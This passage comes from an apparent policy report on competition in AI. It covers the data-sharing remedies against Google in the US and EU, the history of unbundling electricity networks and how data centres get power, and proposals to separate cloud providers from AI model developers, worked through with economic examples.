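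Mehta expected generative AI chatbots to put pressure on Google's search business, which made drastic measures seem less necessary. But he also worried that Google would repeat its conduct with Gemini, so he extended the restrictions to AI products. Google objected that nobody had shown it had market power in those products. It wanted to remain free, for example, to license Google Maps only to phone makers that also installed Gemini. Mehta refused, calling that self-defeating.

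The antitrust scholar Doug Melamed defended the refusal to order a break-up in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies* (2025), finding that Mehta had mostly fitted the remedy to the offence. Sandeep Vaheesan of the Open Markets Institute takes the opposite view in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), objecting that two judges have now found Google guilty of monopolisation and not broken it up. The second judge, Leonie Brinkema, declined in September 2026 to order the sale of Google's advertising technology businesses. If courts are this reluctant to break up a company after proof of illegal conduct, structural separation in AI will probably require legislation.

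### What Google must share, and with whom

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), which took effect in February 2026 and lasts six years, requires Google to share two kinds of data with eligible rivals. The first comes from Google's index, its catalogue of the web. For every page, a rival gets the address, a list of duplicates, the dates when Google first saw the page and last visited it, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. Google must supply this data only once, within 30 days of certifying a rival's eligibility. The plaintiffs had also asked for measures of each page's popularity and quality, and for regular updates.

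The second kind is user data, meaning the queries, clicks and other interactions behind two of Google's ranking systems, Glue and RankEmbed. Google must release it at least twice, and the court will decide how often after that. Google does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals, trained language models, or the user data it uses to train the generative AI in its search engine. The last exclusion is surprising because the decision is so concerned with AI.

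Rivals pay marginal cost, the extra expense of producing their copy. If preparing and delivering a dataset costs Google $2 million, they pay $2 million, no matter how many billions Google spent on the search engine that generated it.

Companies of any size can qualify for Google's search data. A company must offer or plan to offer a search engine, search advertising or an AI product that answers general questions, and show that it intends to invest and compete with Google in search or search advertising. It must also meet security standards, accept audits and pose no risk to national security. The plaintiffs decide which companies qualify, and companies must reapply every year. Mehta named Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI as companies that should have no trouble qualifying, so the remedy against Google could strengthen Microsoft, another hyperscaler.

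While rivals build their own engines, they can also buy Google's live search results on terms no worse than its other customers get. In the first year, they may do this for up to 40 percent of their US queries and must answer the rest themselves or through another supplier. The cap then falls over five years. Buyers may not use these results to train language models, though they may use the shared datasets to improve their products.

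Privacy is the hardest part of sharing search data. In 2006 the internet company AOL published 20 million searches after replacing users' names with numbers, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The plaintiffs must therefore settle the safeguards before Google releases any user data, and Google then has up to six months to put them in place. Recipients may not resell or pass on the data without permission. Mehta still expects the data to contain highly sensitive information about individuals. The National Taxpayers Union's *Google Antitrust Ruling* cites this risk as a reason to welcome his decision to order less than the government wanted. Unlike members of a data co-operative, Google's users have no vote on whether or how their data is shared.

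A technical committee of five experts supervises the arrangement at Google's expense. The Justice Department, a group of states and Google each choose one member, and those three choose the other two. The committee can interview staff and inspect source code, but it reports confidentially to the plaintiffs and may not speak in public. Google can challenge any of its recommendations in court. Mehta wrote that he was "skeptical" of both sides' promise to bring him only their most important disagreements.

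### The appeal and the dispute over compliance

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse the decision to let Google keep paying to be the default search engine. If the payments continue, the states argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google argues that it won by having the better product and broke no law, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the appeals court agrees with Google, both the verdict and the duty to share data will be overturned. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly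 asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

Mehta's scepticism was justified. By late October, Google was complaining to his court that the enforcers' proposals went beyond his order, as Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports.

### The European version

Google handles about 89 percent of European searches, according to *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026). The Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give rival engines its ranking, query, click and view data on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data. The duty has applied to Google since March 2024.

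A company can offer data that is of little use, as Google did in its first attempt. Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, describes a quarterly file that hardly anyone bought. It had about 30 billion rows and was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. A query appeared in it only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That filter protected privacy but removed more than 90 percent of distinct queries, including nearly all the rare ones, which rivals lack.

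In July 2026 the Commission issued a decision of more than 300 pages setting out what Google must do instead. From January 2027 rivals can get daily search records, with locations down to small regions. Google wanted to exclude AI chatbots and to charge what the data was worth, but the Commission rejected both requests. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) explains that chatbots qualify if they can search the web.

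| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A proven antitrust violation | A gatekeeper's duty, with no violation needed |
| Web index | One snapshot | Not covered |
| Queries and clicks | At least two releases | Daily |
| Price | Marginal cost | Based on the cost of sharing |
| Duration | Six-year judgment | Five years of access |
| Supervision | Plaintiffs, technical committee and court | European Commission |

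Anonymising the searcher does not protect other people named in a query, such as a neighbour someone looks up. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, reminded the Commission that EU privacy law still protects these people, and that Google and each recipient are separately responsible for complying. Recipients must also pass external audits, but nobody outside Google audits the cost figures that determine what they pay for the data. DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that markets itself on privacy, raised this complaint in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026). The American committee is better placed to check such figures because it has access to Google's systems.

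### Whether rivals can catch up

The American index data may help rivals less than expected. Most of the expense of building an index comes from choosing which pages to visit and visiting them, and a list of addresses saves little of that. Mehta thought rivals could learn from the snapshot which pages Google visits often, but Tech Policy Press points out that the snapshot shows only the latest visit to each page. A newspaper's front page and an old recipe might both carry yesterday's date, even though Google visits the front page every few minutes and the recipe once a year. A second snapshot would reveal the difference, but the order does not provide one. The user data will also age quickly, since Google says 15 percent of each day's queries are new.

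Europe's daily feed avoids most of these problems, so it will be the better test. Still, data alone may not get many users to switch from Google. In an experiment published in 2025, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and three other economists paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and a third chose to stay with it. Many had apparently underrated Bing or never thought about switching. The economists also studied Microsoft's search logs and estimated that giving Bing access to Google's click and query data would change market shares only slightly. These findings support the states' case against default payments. The estimate may not apply to a start-up, which has far less data than Bing and so more to gain.

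AI companies could benefit most from the shared data, because people already have a reason to try their products. In 2025 ChatGPT received an estimated 38 million search-like prompts a day, compared with roughly 14 billion searches on Google, though ChatGPT's search audience has grown quickly since.

### Whether sharing weakens investment

The free-market think tank AEI asks in *Google Avoids Breakup but Faces New Data Sharing Requirements* what will stop rivals from relying on Google's work instead of doing their own. Mehta's answers were the falling cap on bought results, the annual check that a company still plans to compete, and the one-time release of the index. He cited Brave, a browser company whose search engine became fully independent within about two years. These limits encourage investment, but they also make the American data less useful.

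Google's own incentives look safer. It collects clicks as a by-product of running a search engine and would probably not stop because others could see them. It also keeps the algorithms that turn clicks into rankings. The objection is stronger for future data, because an AI company would have much less reason to commission expensive expert-written training examples if it then had to hand them over for the cost of copying.

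### Whether the remedy came too late

More than five years passed between the government's complaint and the date the judgment took effect, and Google's feedback loop kept running throughout. Baer and Wheeler criticise this kind of delay. They had already used the search ruling to call for forward-looking rules on AI in *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (Wheeler and Baer, 2025).

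The European record only partly supports the case for setting rules in advance. Under the Digital Markets Act, regulators did not have to spend time proving that Google had harmed competition, but they still had to work out details such as filters and prices. Google could nominally comply while it argued with them, so by January 2027 rivals will have waited more than four years since the Act became law for a usable dataset.

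The delay also had one advantage, because by the remedies trial Mehta could see that search and AI assistants were converging. If he had ruled in 2021, his order would probably have left out chatbots.

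## Electricity: separating networks from generators, and who powers data centres

Judge Mehta refused to break up Google, but governments have been splitting electricity companies since the 1990s, usually without first proving that any of them broke the law. For most of the twentieth century, a single utility generated a region's power, carried it over its own wires and sold it to households. Reformers wanted power plants to compete, but the wires remained a monopoly because a second set of lines along every street would be too expensive. Each new generator therefore had to reach customers through a network owned by a competitor.

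### How a network owner can shut out rival generators

Suppose a utility's plant produces power for $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a newcomer can do it for $40. An American home uses about one MWh every five weeks. If the utility charges $12 to carry each MWh, the newcomer's power costs $52 delivered. The utility can bill its own plant the same $12, but that payment never leaves the company, so it can still sell at $51 and keep its customers even though its plant is less efficient.

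A regulator can cap the $12, but preventing delay is harder. The utility decides how long to study a new plant's connection, which upgrades the plant's owner must pay for and whether a line is full. Its network staff also know when rival plants will run, which is useful to their colleagues who trade power.

The hardest problem is lines that nobody builds. If a new line brought in cheap power from a neighbouring region and lowered the local price by $5 per MWh, a utility with 2,000 megawatts of plant running around the clock would lose $10,000 an hour, or about $88 million a year. It would therefore have a financial reason to judge the line unnecessary. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2009/72/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) describes an "inherent risk of discrimination" both in how integrated companies run their networks and in how much they invest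 in them.

### From separate accounts to separate owners

| Degree of unbundling | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Keep separate books for wires and generation | EU directive of 1996 |
| Management | Separate the staff and decisions of the two businesses | US Orders 888 and 889, 1996 |
| Legal entity | Put the wires in their own company, which the parent may still own | EU directive of 2003 |
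| Ownership | Give up control of either the wires or the power plants | Main option in the EU directive of 2009 |

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales in the United States, chose a neutrality rule. Its Order 888 required utilities with transmission lines to publish their transmission prices and serve all customers without discrimination, as Knowledge Problem's *Vertical Integration and Wholesale Power Markets* explains. The utilities had to pay the same prices to transmit power for their own wholesale sales. Order 889 made them post their spare transmission capacity online and separate the staff who ran the lines from those who traded power. FERC did not force utilities to sell assets. In 1999 it encouraged them to let regional grid operators, which own neither wires nor plants, run their lines. The largest, PJM,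 serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois.

Europe went further after milder rules fell short. The preamble to the EU's 2009 electricity directive says that legal and management separation had not "led to effective unbundling", and that only removing the incentive to discriminate against competitors would work. From March 2012, the basic rule barred anyone who controlled a generator or supplier from also controlling a transmission network. Companies that were already integrated in September 2009 could keep their lines if their governments agreed, either by letting an independent operator run them or by holding them in a subsidiary under strict rules on its independence. France chose the subsidiary option, and its dominant generator, EDF, kept the national grid company. The German utility E.ON had already agreed to sell its high-voltage network to settle an antitrust case.

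The directive also lets governments exempt local distribution companies with fewer than 100,000 customers from legal separation, since a small town's utility would struggle to pay for two management teams.

### What happened to costs and prices

About half of American states approved some form of retail competition in the late 1990s and the others kept the old system, so economists could compare the two groups. *Do Markets Reduce Costs?*, by Fabrizio, Rose and Wolfram, is the best-known study of costs and covers 647 large fossil-fuel plants from 1981 to 1999. It found that, for the same output, investor-owned plants in restructuring states cut their labour and other non-fuel costs by 3 to 5 percent relative to investor-owned plants elsewhere. Relative to plants owned by governments and co-operatives, which the reforms barely affected, the reductions were 6 percent for labour and 12 percent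 for non-fuel expenses.

These savings are modest because fuel is the main running cost of such plants. If non-fuel expenses are a quarter of running costs, cutting them by 5 percent lowers the total by 1.25 percent. The economists found little sign that restructuring made plants burn less fuel, though their fuel data were too noisy to rule this out. The study also dates restructuring from a state's first formal hearing on it, so it mostly measures how managers prepared for competition, before many plants had changed hands.

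Later research found other gains. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulated nuclear plants produced 10 percent more power. Steve Cicala found that coal and gas plants bought fuel more cheaply and that regional markets made better use of the cheapest plants.

Consumers may not have benefited from deregulation. MacKay and Mercadal's *Deregulation, Market Power, and Prices* (2022) tracked electricity from plant to customer in each utility's territory from 1994 to 2016, and compared utilities in deregulated states with similar ones in states that kept regulated prices. Generation costs fell in the deregulated states, but the gap between the retail price and the marginal cost of generation grew by $15 per MWh between 2000 and 2016. That is 19 percent of the 1999 price, or roughly $150 a year for a typical home. About $9 of the $15 arose in wholesale markets, where few generators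 compete for a given area at a given moment.

Other economists dispute this. *Have Electricity Prices Risen Due to Market Power?* (Knowledge Problem) cites the economist Jim Bushnell's point that California's prices are high for many reasons, and that the other restructured states look much like the regulated ones. *Retail Electricity Market Restructuring and Retail Rates* (Rose, Tarufelli and Upton, 2024) found that rates rose at first but that the difference had vanished after twelve years. *Price freezes and gas pass-through* (Hill, 2023) found that prices fell by an average of $1.50 per MWh, although industrial customers paid more. The evidence for lower costs is fairly solid, but the evidence on prices is mixed, and none of these studies found a large gain for consumers.

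Part of the problem is that some utilities separated in name only. Many transferred their plants to a sister company under the same parent, then bought the power back under contract. MacKay and Mercadal therefore distinguish "apparent" from "effective" deregulation, and found that contracts between affiliates delayed effective deregulation by many years.

### When separation raised prices

Restructuring also loosened the link between generating power and selling it to households, and here separation could do harm. A company that generates *q* MWh and has promised to supply *r* MWh to its own retail customers at a fixed price gains from a rise in the wholesale price only on the difference:

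gain = (*q* − *r*) × rise in wholesale price

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 MWh in an hour and the price rises by $10 per MWh. It earns an extra $10,000 if it has sold none of that output in advance. If it has already sold 900 MWh at a fixed price, it earns only $1,000 more, so it has much less reason to hold back output to push up the price.

James Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia tested this idea in 2008 with data from California, New England and PJM for the summer of 1999. They simulated prices from the plants' costs, the level of demand and the number of competitors. Their model predicted far higher prices in the two eastern markets than customers paid when it left out the retail commitments, but came close when it included them. California had discouraged such commitments, and its utilities had sold many of their plants and bought power on the spot market. When wholesale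 prices soared in 2000, the state's largest utility went bankrupt within a year. The simulations cannot prove that the lack of commitments caused the crisis, since a drought and market manipulation also contributed, but they suggest that separating power plants from retail supply can be expensive.

This complicates the use of electricity as a precedent for separating cloud computing from AI models. Separating the wires from the power plants removed a reason to discriminate against competitors, but separating the plants from retail customers removed a restraint on prices. Anyone proposing a split in AI has to show which of these separations it resembles. A cloud company that owns a model has the same reason as a network owner to disadvantage rivals, but it competes with other clouds, whereas a town has only one set of wires. The restraint from serving retail customers depended on retail prices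 being fixed in advance, and AI companies can usually change their prices at will.

These studies also provide little evidence about invention. A megawatt-hour is the same product whoever makes it, and Fabrizio and her colleagues measured how cheaply existing plants produced it. They wrote that they had only "a handful of anecdotes" about investment after restructuring. In AI, it matters much more whether separation would speed up or slow down the development of better models than whether it would trim operating costs.

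### Technology companies buy into power

AI companies began as electricity customers and have entered the industry mainly because they cannot get enough power quickly. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (New Labor Forum, 2026) cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centres could use between 6.7 and 12 percent of American electricity by 2028, and reports that buyers of large gas turbines wait five to seven years for delivery. PJM holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to making their plants available in a future year. In the auction for 2027–28, these commitments fell 6.6 gigawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for reliability, according to a June order (FERC, 2026).

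Google has gone furthest in owning power generation. Its parent, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect, a developer of power projects, for $4.75 billion plus debt. In June 2026 the two companies launched a project in northern Texas that puts over a gigawatt of wind, solar, batteries and gas next to a new data centre (Patel (2026), in *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center*).

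Long contracts for electricity are more common than purchases of companies. Microsoft has agreed to buy 20 years of output from a reactor that the power company Constellation is restarting at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In July 2026 Google agreed to buy all the output of an Arkansas solar project (Dent 2026, *Google bought all of a major solar farm's output*). The project should have 2.5 gigawatts of capacity by 2029. Solar farms average perhaps a quarter of their maximum output, so the project would cover about a third of what OpenAI's computers needed at the end of 2025.

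None of this gives a technology company a large share of American generating capacity, which totals about 1,300 gigawatts. FERC already checks whether companies that sell wholesale electricity have market power, and one of its tests is whether a seller's share of the regional market reaches 20 percent. Google would be far below that. The test is also designed for sellers, so it would not cover an AI company that consumes all the power it generates.

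AI companies compete for steady power at sites that can connect soon, which is much scarcer than electricity in general. Analysts attributed Google's contract with the geothermal developer Fervo, whose wells can run day and night, to this scarcity (DiGangi (2026), in *Fervo-Google geothermal deal underscores baseload power scarcity, analysts say*). A company that controls several such sites could open data centres years before a rival with equally good chips, even if it controlled only a tiny share of national generation.

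### Who gets connected

A new power plant or large customer has to apply to connect to the grid. Engineers then study whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades are needed. American power plants completed in 2023 typically began operating about five years after they applied.

Data-centre developers can shorten the wait by building beside a power plant and drawing electricity from it directly, an arrangement called co-location. Constellation, which owns the largest American nuclear fleet, complained to FERC that PJM had no clear rules for this. FERC agreed in December 2025 and told PJM to offer new types of transmission service, according to Mondaq's *FERC Mandates New Transmission Services to Accommodate Data Centers*. Under "firm contract demand", a 500-megawatt data centre beside a 400-megawatt plant could reserve and pay for just 100 megawatts from the grid. Under the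 non-firm version, it could use the grid only when there was room, and the operator would cut it off before firm customers. An interim service lets a customer start on non-firm terms while the grid's owner finishes the upgrades.

If a data centre's own power plant breaks down, the centre may need 500 megawatts from the grid instead of its usual 100, and other customers will have paid for the reserve that makes this possible. FERC found that PJM's planning did not fully account for customers with their own generators. In June 2026 it accepted a 50-megawatt threshold for new limits on subtracting such generation from a customer's demand. It considered the threshold strict enough to protect reliability without being too restrictive (Blank Rome, 2026). Certrec reports that Commissioner Judy Chang wanted a minimum charge so that large customers would always pay something for relying on the grid.

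PJM's board also proposed that large customers either bring their own new capacity or accept power cuts when PJM asked for them. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October 2026, finding that the cuts intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026).

The rest of the country has no settled rules yet. The Energy Department had asked FERC to consider a national rule, including a 60-day study for large customers that could reduce their demand or run their own generators. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the six regional operators under its authority to justify their existing rules or propose better ones. It asked for faster studies, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and services for customers with flexible demand. It let each region define a "large" customer and left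 the states' power over retail rates and plant siting unchanged. Operators filed proposals in mid-November. PJM now wants to study large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review (Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

All these rules treat customers according to their size and behaviour, regardless of who owns them. A 300-megawatt steelworks and a 300-megawatt data centre pose much the same problem for the grid. The rules affect competition in AI only as a by-product, and no one at FERC is responsible for measuring that effect.

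Separating wires from generation has not ended disputes over access. In August 2026 the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused ComEd, the Chicago-area utility, of using monopoly power to block a data centre (Utility Dive). ComEd's parent, Exelon, had spun off its power plants as Constellation in 2022, so whether or not the accusation is true, ComEd had no plants of its own to favour. A company that owns only wires can still be slow, overcharge or protect its income from the network, so it still needs a regulator after the break-up.

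### Proposals to limit AI companies' control of power

The AI Now Institute proposes structural separation for energy as well as for cloud computing. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests preventing "Big Tech companies from owning energy companies and data centers", and private-equity firms from owning utilities and power companies. The wording on Big Tech could mean either that Google must choose between its data centres and its power company, or that it may own neither. The paper also calls for closer review of mergers and partnerships involving Big Tech or private-equity firms, and for rules set in advance to stop companies favouring their own products.

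The United States once had such a law, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which broke up sprawling utility holding companies and made it hard for companies in other industries to control a utility. When Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, bought about three-quarters of the economic interest in the utility MidAmerican in 2000, it took less than 10 percent of the votes so that it would stay outside the Act. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, partly to attract investment.

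The case for a ban is clearest where one owner would have both a local network and data centres that depend on it. BlackRock's infrastructure arm co-owns the parent of Minnesota Power, a utility in the north of the state. In October 2025, a group including that arm, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned, a large data-centre company. If Aligned wanted to build in the utility's territory, the shared owner would have a reason to connect it before its competitors. State regulators could watch for this, but European experience suggests that it is easier to remove the incentive than to police it.

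Google's ownership of Intersect is different because Intersect builds power plants and doesn't control other companies' access to the grid. Rivals can hire other developers. If Google bought so many developers, sites or turbine orders that too few were left for rivals, merger review could address the problem without a general ban.

A ban on ownership would also be easy to get around. If Google sold Intersect and signed 20-year contracts for everything Intersect produced, Google would still decide where most of the power went. American utilities did something similar when they bought power from their own sister companies. An effective ban would have to cover long exclusive contracts, but developers often need them to get loans.

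The institute's other proposals apply regardless of who owns the plants. It wants data centres to buy zero-emission power that is new, local and available at all hours. It also wants large customers to bear the costs they cause. AI Now Institute's *Ratepayer Protections* cites a Texas law that makes customers using 75 megawatts or more pay transmission fees and upfront costs. But the same law allows new gas plants that serve a data centre directly, which the institute wants states to prohibit. Public Citizen, a consumer group, accuses technology companies of shifting the cost of new infrastructure onto households.

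Companies that build their own supply reply, with good reason, that they are relieving the grid. A data centre that gets most of its power on site can contract for less grid service and may avoid expensive network upgrades, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* (Mondaq). Technology companies can also afford to back unproven plants whose cost a regulated utility would hesitate to pass on to its customers.

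How much relief the grid gets depends on whether the supply is additional. If a 1,000-megawatt data centre opens beside a new 1,000-megawatt plant, the balance of supply and demand for everyone else is roughly unchanged. If it takes the output of an existing nuclear plant, the region has to replace 1,000 megawatts. New gas plants fall in between while turbines are scarce, because a data centre may take a turbine that a utility had hoped to install.

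Rules that reward self-supply could increase concentration in AI. Suppose that building its own power plant gets a developer connected in two years instead of six, and that the plant costs $2 billion. Amazon or Google takes in that much revenue in a day or two, but a small cloud company would have to borrow the money before it had any customers. It might rent space from a hyperscaler instead. Grid operators could reduce this advantage by treating a contract with an independent generator, or a promise to cut demand at peak times, as equivalent to owning a plant, because a small company can pause a training run more easily than it can build a power station.

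## Separating cloud computing from AI models

No government has yet made a company choose between running a cloud and developing AI models. The most detailed plans for such a rule come from a small group of American scholars and policy analysts, most connected with the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University. The plans are based on old railroad and telephone rules. They combine structural separation with neutrality rules, but differ in how much they rely on each.

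### What the scholars propose

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose separating cloud computing from everything built on top of it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would sell compute much as a utility sells electricity, with no models or applications of their own to favour. The law professors would let cloud companies keep designing chips if regulators thought the combination worked well, but they do not say which agency would decide.

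Narechania and Sitaraman prefer separation to neutrality mainly because it is easier to enforce. Anyone can see whether a cloud company owns a model developer. To enforce neutrality, a regulator has to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from customers who depend on the company and may be afraid to speak up. The two therefore think neutrality may be only "second-best" on its own, but they still want it alongside separation, since a cloud company with no models could overcharge some developers or turn them away. For chips, data and models, they suggest neutrality rules alone.

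Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, turns the idea into a draft bill for Congress. It covers every company that rents out computing infrastructure or a platform for running software, and any company that owns such a business. From one year after the bill became law, these companies could not own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. Amazon uses AI throughout its shop, so it would have to give up AWS. Holding 25 percent of a company's shares would count as control. A much smaller stake would count as a beneficial interest if it gave access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategic decisions. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

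The bill has no size threshold. Ramzanali argues that small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and that newcomers should meet the same standards as everyone else. The lack of a threshold could hurt the challengers he wants to help. CoreWeave, for example, would probably have to sell Weights & Biases, a maker of software for AI developers that it bought in 2025.

The bill also exempts private clouds, meaning computers that a company runs only for itself, so Meta could keep training models in its own data centres. Ramzanali concedes that this leaves some vertical integration in place, but he wants to spare the many ordinary companies that run their own servers. The exemption would tempt Google to stop renting compute to outsiders and keep its TPUs for Gemini. That would comply with the law, but other developers would lose one of their main suppliers.

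A second part of the bill requires the remaining cloud companies to be neutral. They would have to offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality, and publish their terms. They could not give volume discounts or free credits, charge customers for moving data out, or use confidential information about customers to plan other products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Justice Department and the states would enforce the law, and injured companies could sue for three times their losses.

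Ramzanali points out that shareholders in a forced sale receive shares or cash for what they give up, so the sale is not a fine. Some investors have long thought that AWS would be worth more on its own. If they are right, it is odd that Amazon's board has not sold it. The directors may like running a larger company, but they may also know of benefits from integration that outsiders miss.

### Neutrality for AI models

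The Accelerator's other proposal covers applications built on AI models. In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) want model developers to treat the companies that build these applications fairly. They propose this neutrality instead of separation, so OpenAI could keep both ChatGPT and the models behind it but could not give a competing chatbot slower service or a worse price without good reason.

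Their example is Windsurf, a coding tool whose default model was based on Anthropic's Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under a week's notice that it was ending direct access to several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also had its own coding tool, Claude Code. Some users left Windsurf for competitors. The sale to OpenAI collapsed, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and another company bought what remained. Windsurf later offered Claude again.

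Ramzanali and Rajan's rule might not have prevented the cut-off, although they believe it would have. Their draft forbids "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination between "similarly situated" customers, wording they took from the Communications Act of 1934. Anthropic could have argued that a customer about to join OpenAI, its main competitor, was not in the same situation as others, and that it had good reason not to let OpenAI study its models closely. A court would have had to decide, probably long after Windsurf's users had left.

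The draft allows different service levels at different prices, and lets developers refuse customers for reasons of security, fraud or sanctions. It bans charges for switching to another model and prevents developers from using an application's confidential data to compete with it. Congress would still have to decide who would enforce it. The draft also defines a foundation model too broadly, as any AI component that uses computation or statistics to turn inputs into outputs. A small company selling a spam filter would therefore have to publish its prices and service policies, as OpenAI would.

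Whether the model layer needs such a rule depends on whether high concentration is harmful even when the market leader changes. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,770, well above the American threshold for high concentration. But two years earlier, OpenAI had half the market. Ramzanali and Rajan reply that a series of short monopolies can be as bad for application developers as one long one. A start-up that loses access to a model for six months may go out of business before the leader changes again.

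### Railroads and the telephone company

The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 imposed neutrality on American railroads by requiring them to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them and treat shippers alike. But some railroads in Pennsylvania also owned coal mines, and independent mines had to send their coal over a competitor's tracks. In 1906, the commodities clause of the Hepburn Act barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced or owned. The clause exempted timber and anything a railroad needed for its own operations. Ramzanali's bill has a similar exception for AI that a cloud company uses only to run its cloud.

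Narechania and Sitaraman describe the clause as covering the goods of any company in which a railroad had a stake. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly, holding in 1909 that a railroad could carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, as long as it had no interest in the coal itself. Railroads then moved their coal businesses into separate companies, and the government spent years proving that some of these were separate only on paper. The Court did not order the break-up of the Reading, one of the largest combinations of railroads and mines, until 1920. Ramzanali's broad term "beneficial interest" would close this gap, but it would also cover many investments that give no control.

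The telephone break-up was cleaner. AT&T owned most of the country's local networks, the dominant long-distance service and the factories that made the equipment. Long-distance competitors had to reach customers through AT&T's local lines, and they complained that AT&T obstructed them. The Justice Department sued in 1974, and AT&T settled in 1982. In 1984 it gave up its local networks, which became seven regional companies. Like Ramzanali's bill, the settlement combined separation with a neutrality rule. It barred the regional companies from offering long-distance service and making equipment, and it required them to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms.

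AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent to less than 60 percent over the next decade. Prices fell too, though partly because regulators cut the fees that carriers paid to local networks. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by about a fifth after the break-up, driven by companies outside the old Bell System. This is better evidence on invention than the electricity studies offer, but it comes from a single case, and AT&T had been a regulated monopoly for decades. Congress let the regional companies back into long distance in 1996, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005.

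### Why splitting two monopolies can raise prices

Suppose one company has the only cloud and the only AI model. Users buy *Q* units of AI service when the price is *P* = 100 − *Q*. Each unit of service requires one unit of compute, and for simplicity neither the compute nor the model costs anything to supply. The company's profit is (100 − *Q*) × *Q*, which is highest when *Q* is 50. It charges 50, sells 50 units and earns 2,500.

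Now split the company in two. The cloud company charges *w* for each unit of compute, and the model company pays this and sets the price to users. The model company's profit is:

(*P* − *w*) × (100 − *P*)

This is highest when *P* = (100 + *w*) / 2, which leaves sales of (100 − *w*) / 2. The cloud company knows this, so it sets *w* at 50, which maximises its own profit, *w* × (100 − *w*) / 2. The model company then adds 25, so users pay 75 and buy only 25 units. The cloud company earns 1,250 and the model company 625, less in total than the single company earned. Economists call this double marginalisation, and it happens because each company ignores how its mark-up reduces the other's sales.

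Competition between model makers shrinks the second mark-up. With two model makers, each choosing how much to sell based on the other's output, the price falls to about 67. With many, it falls to what they pay for compute. The users' benefit in the table is the amount they would have been willing to pay above the price.

| Market structure | Price | Units sold | Total profit | Users' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
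| One company owns the cloud and the model | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| One cloud company, one separate model company | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 313 |
| One cloud company, two model companies | 67 | 33 | 2,222 | 556 |
| One cloud company, many model companies | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

So even when model makers compete fiercely, separation in this example only avoids raising the price of AI. It does not lower the price, because the cloud company still charges the monopoly price for compute. The price would fall below 50 only if cloud companies competed too.

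A contract can also remove the second mark-up. The cloud company could charge a single model company a fixed fee of 1,800 and nothing per unit. The model company would then set a price of 50, earn 2,500 and keep 700 after the fee, and both companies would make more than under the simple split. Cloud contracts that give discounts to customers who commit to spend a large sum work roughly this way, since extra use costs customers little or nothing until they use up the commitment. Ramzanali's bill would ban these discounts. If model makers had market power after the separation, that ban could leave users paying both mark-ups.

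### When shutting out rivals pays

In the last row of the table, the cloud company already collects the whole monopoly profit of 2,500 by selling compute to competing model makers. It would gain nothing from foreclosure, that is, from adding a model of its own and cutting them off. Economists associated with the University of Chicago used this argument to defend vertical mergers, but it holds only if the cloud company can charge as much as it likes for compute.

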